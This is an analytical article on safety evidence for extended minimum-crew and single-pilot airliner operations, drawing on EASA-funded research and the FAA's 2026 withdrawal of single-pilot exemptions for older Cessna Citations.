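Airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit during cruise. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and calls for 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot may take control. An eMCO rest period would be about three times as long, and the other pilot could talk to someone awake only by radio or by calling the cabin.

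The recovery time is necessary because people are groggy when they wake, a state known as sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that this state can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real one.

In the A350 experiment, a pilot who had just woken was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this difficult, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to sit and watch during an emergency. They are probably right, so a safety case should not depend on the captain staying silent. The cockpit has to be safe even when a half-awake captain is giving orders.

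Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a rest period. However, the resting pilot had been woken for another reason and was already back in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. The test therefore left out the worst part of the problem, when the pilot flying has to deal with a fire alone while the other is still asleep. Pilots also said they found it hard to work as a crew again after an interruption.

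Loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. A sleeping pilot might have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask within 15 seconds. Automatic emergency descent would be a good safeguard.

A pilot alone at the controls would also have to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. Rutten and colleagues point out that a pilot who could not wait would in effect be incapacitated while the other was still recovering from sleep. Airlines could shorten the rest periods, but the pilots would then sleep less and have to brief each other more often.

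### Security

If the rest area is outside the cockpit door, an unruly passenger or hijacker could stop the resting pilot from getting back to the cockpit. A bunk behind the door would solve that problem but not the others.

Attackers can also jam satellite navigation or transmit false signals that make an aircraft miscalculate its position. A false position may look normal and trigger no warning, so detecting it depends on an alert pilot with another source of information. A second pilot helps only if they check different evidence, since two people who trust the same false display will make the same mistake.

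If a pilot on the ground replaced one of the two in the cockpit, safety would depend on the radio link. An attacker who could imitate the ground station might be able to send commands to the aircraft, and jamming the link would cut off the ground pilot. Encryption would help against false commands but would not stop jamming.

### One pilot for the whole flight

In their report on SiPO, Rutten and colleagues discuss several ways to replace the second pilot. Airlines could fly today's aircraft with one pilot and change only the rules and training, but the researchers reject this as unsafe. A trained cabin crew member could act as a backup pilot, but would need regular practice, and a cargo airline would have to carry an extra person. Someone on the ground could assist one flight continuously, but this would save no pilots. The remaining options are more automation or a ground operator who looks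 after several flights and helps when one gets into trouble.

The ground operator would have much the same difficulty as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, but might be hundreds of miles from the aircraft. If a storm closed a large airport, several flights might need help at once, when each had the least time to wait.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner "must be capable of autonomous flight", including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would then be useful mainly for decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen. As Bainbridge described, people in this position get little practice for the hardest decisions.

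Rutten and colleagues also use a grid from a 2015 NASA presentation by Johnson that combines the state of the pilot with the state of the flight. The hardest combination is an incapacitated pilot in an aircraft that also has a technical, weather or operational problem. A safety case could not simply multiply the two probabilities to show that this combination is very rare, because both problems can have the same cause. For example, a fire could damage the aircraft while its toxic smoke disabled the pilot.

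One pilot can be enough for small aircraft in some conditions. EASA has certified jets such as the Pilatus PC-24 and HondaJet for a single pilot, and one pilot may also fly some turboprops with up to 19 passenger seats. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners, which may carry ten to a hundred times as many people. A single-pilot airliner could therefore match the safety record of a small jet and still fall short of the level expected of airliners.

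### Responses and remaining work

In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said its aims for eMCO included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims closely match the hazards in the study, so Airbus has evidently thought about the right problems. But Rutten and colleagues could not judge its solutions because the manufacturers had not explained how the aircraft would achieve them.

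Pilots' associations objected to the idea before and after the study. According to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, the European Cockpit Association regards single-pilot operations as gambling with safety. Tony Lucas, an A330 captain who leads an Australian pilots' association, told the magazine that things happen quite quickly when they go wrong. Smoke or a loss of pressure does develop quickly, but a passenger's illness in cruise tends to do so less quickly. The case for eMCO depends on how often fast emergencies occur.

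EASA published the research to inform its rulemaking on smaller crews, but the reports carry a disclaimer that they give the contractors' opinions and do not bind the agency. Before eMCO could be considered equally safe, according to the researchers, its supporters would need to provide:

- detection of total and partial incapacitation as good as a colleague's, which they take to mean within about 90 seconds;
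- a cross-check that catches as many mistakes as a second pilot;
- systems and procedures that let one pilot handle failures;
- realistic rules for what a pilot may do immediately after waking;
- briefings that bring the resting pilot up to date, including after an interrupted rest;
- a solution for toilet breaks.

SiPO would also require almost instant detection of incapacitation near the ground, automation that could complete a take-off or landing, and a secure link if the design relied on a ground operator. Several items on both lists would also be useful with two pilots. For example, airlines could use a drowsiness detector in today's cockpits and find out how often it was wrong while a second pilot was there to check.

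The study also found little economic benefit in eMCO, because it assumed that limits on pilots' flying hours would stay the same. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the study's own definition of eMCO as a way to extend flight time with only two pilots. If regulators relaxed the limits, airlines could save money by carrying fewer pilots, but each pilot would work a longer day. The finding is therefore weak evidence that airlines have nothing to gain from eMCO.

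### The Cessna Citation exemptions

In September 2026 the FAA decided to end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. The agency had allowed this since 1984. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives accident data as one reason. Over 18 years, the older jets had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified for one pilot.

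Both groups in this comparison flew with one pilot, so the number of pilots cannot by itself explain the difference, and the result is not evidence that a second pilot halves the risk. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, compared the exempted flights with two-pilot operations. That comparison would be more relevant to crew size, but it is not the one in the notice.

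Differences between the aircraft may explain part of the gap. To get an aircraft approved for one pilot, a manufacturer has to show that a single person can reach the controls and manage the workload. EASA's approvals of such jets also restrict changes to the cockpit equipment and layout that it tested. Cessna designed the exempted Citations for two pilots, so a lone pilot may have had more to do and less help from cockpit equipment. These Citations are also older designs, which could affect their accident rate regardless of how many pilots are aboard.

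Training is another possible explanation. The FAA found incomplete records, required flight training that was done in a ground device, and improper tests, some with falsified records. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemptions or could not extend them because they broke the conditions or failed to answer the FAA's questions. In May 2025, a crash near San Diego killed all six people aboard. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier, but investigators have not yet established the cause of the crash.

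The FAA also calculated accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, as AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* points out. The two are related by

accidents per hour = accidents per aircraft ÷ hours flown per aircraft

The two groups would be equally safe per hour if the older jets flew twice as many hours each, but the older jets would be four times as dangerous if they flew half as many. The agency also had to assume how many pilots were aboard in some accidents. It calls these assumptions conservative, but outsiders cannot check them without the data. In a letter of 29 September, two industry groups complained that the FAA had not released the data and asked for a 90-day pause, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*.

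The decision was reasonable, even though the accident figures are weak. The exemptions belonged to training companies, which had no continuing responsibility for the pilots they approved. Once an exemption ends, the pilots who relied on it must fly with a qualified second pilot, according to the legal news site Mondaq, but a pilot might not know that it has ended. This problem would be smaller at an airline, which trains its pilots and is responsible for their flights.

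The FAA has also changed the evidence it requires. In granting the first exemption in 1984, it noted that no data specifically showed that one pilot in the version certified for one was less safe than two in the version certified for two. In 2026 it emphasised that an exemption must provide an equivalent level of safety or not harm safety. Rutten and colleagues applied a similar test to eMCO. The difference matters a great deal when accidents are rare, because an applicant without enough data could pass the 1984 test but fail the 2026 one.

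For airliners, the Citation case is mainly a warning against taking a pilot out of a cockpit designed for two. The jets certified for one pilot did better, which is slightly encouraging for Airbus's proposal to redesign the cockpit before removing a pilot. But the case does not show that those jets were as safe as similar jets with two pilots.

Industry groups have since suggested that the FAA could allow single-pilot flights again if owners modified the older Citations under a supplemental type certificate and pilots received more training. Bedford was open to the idea, but AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reported in October 2026 that the FAA had not changed its policy. If the agency approves such modifications, it should record hours flown and crew size from the start. Comparing modified jets flown by one pilot with the same models flown by two would then give much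 better evidence of the second pilot's value.
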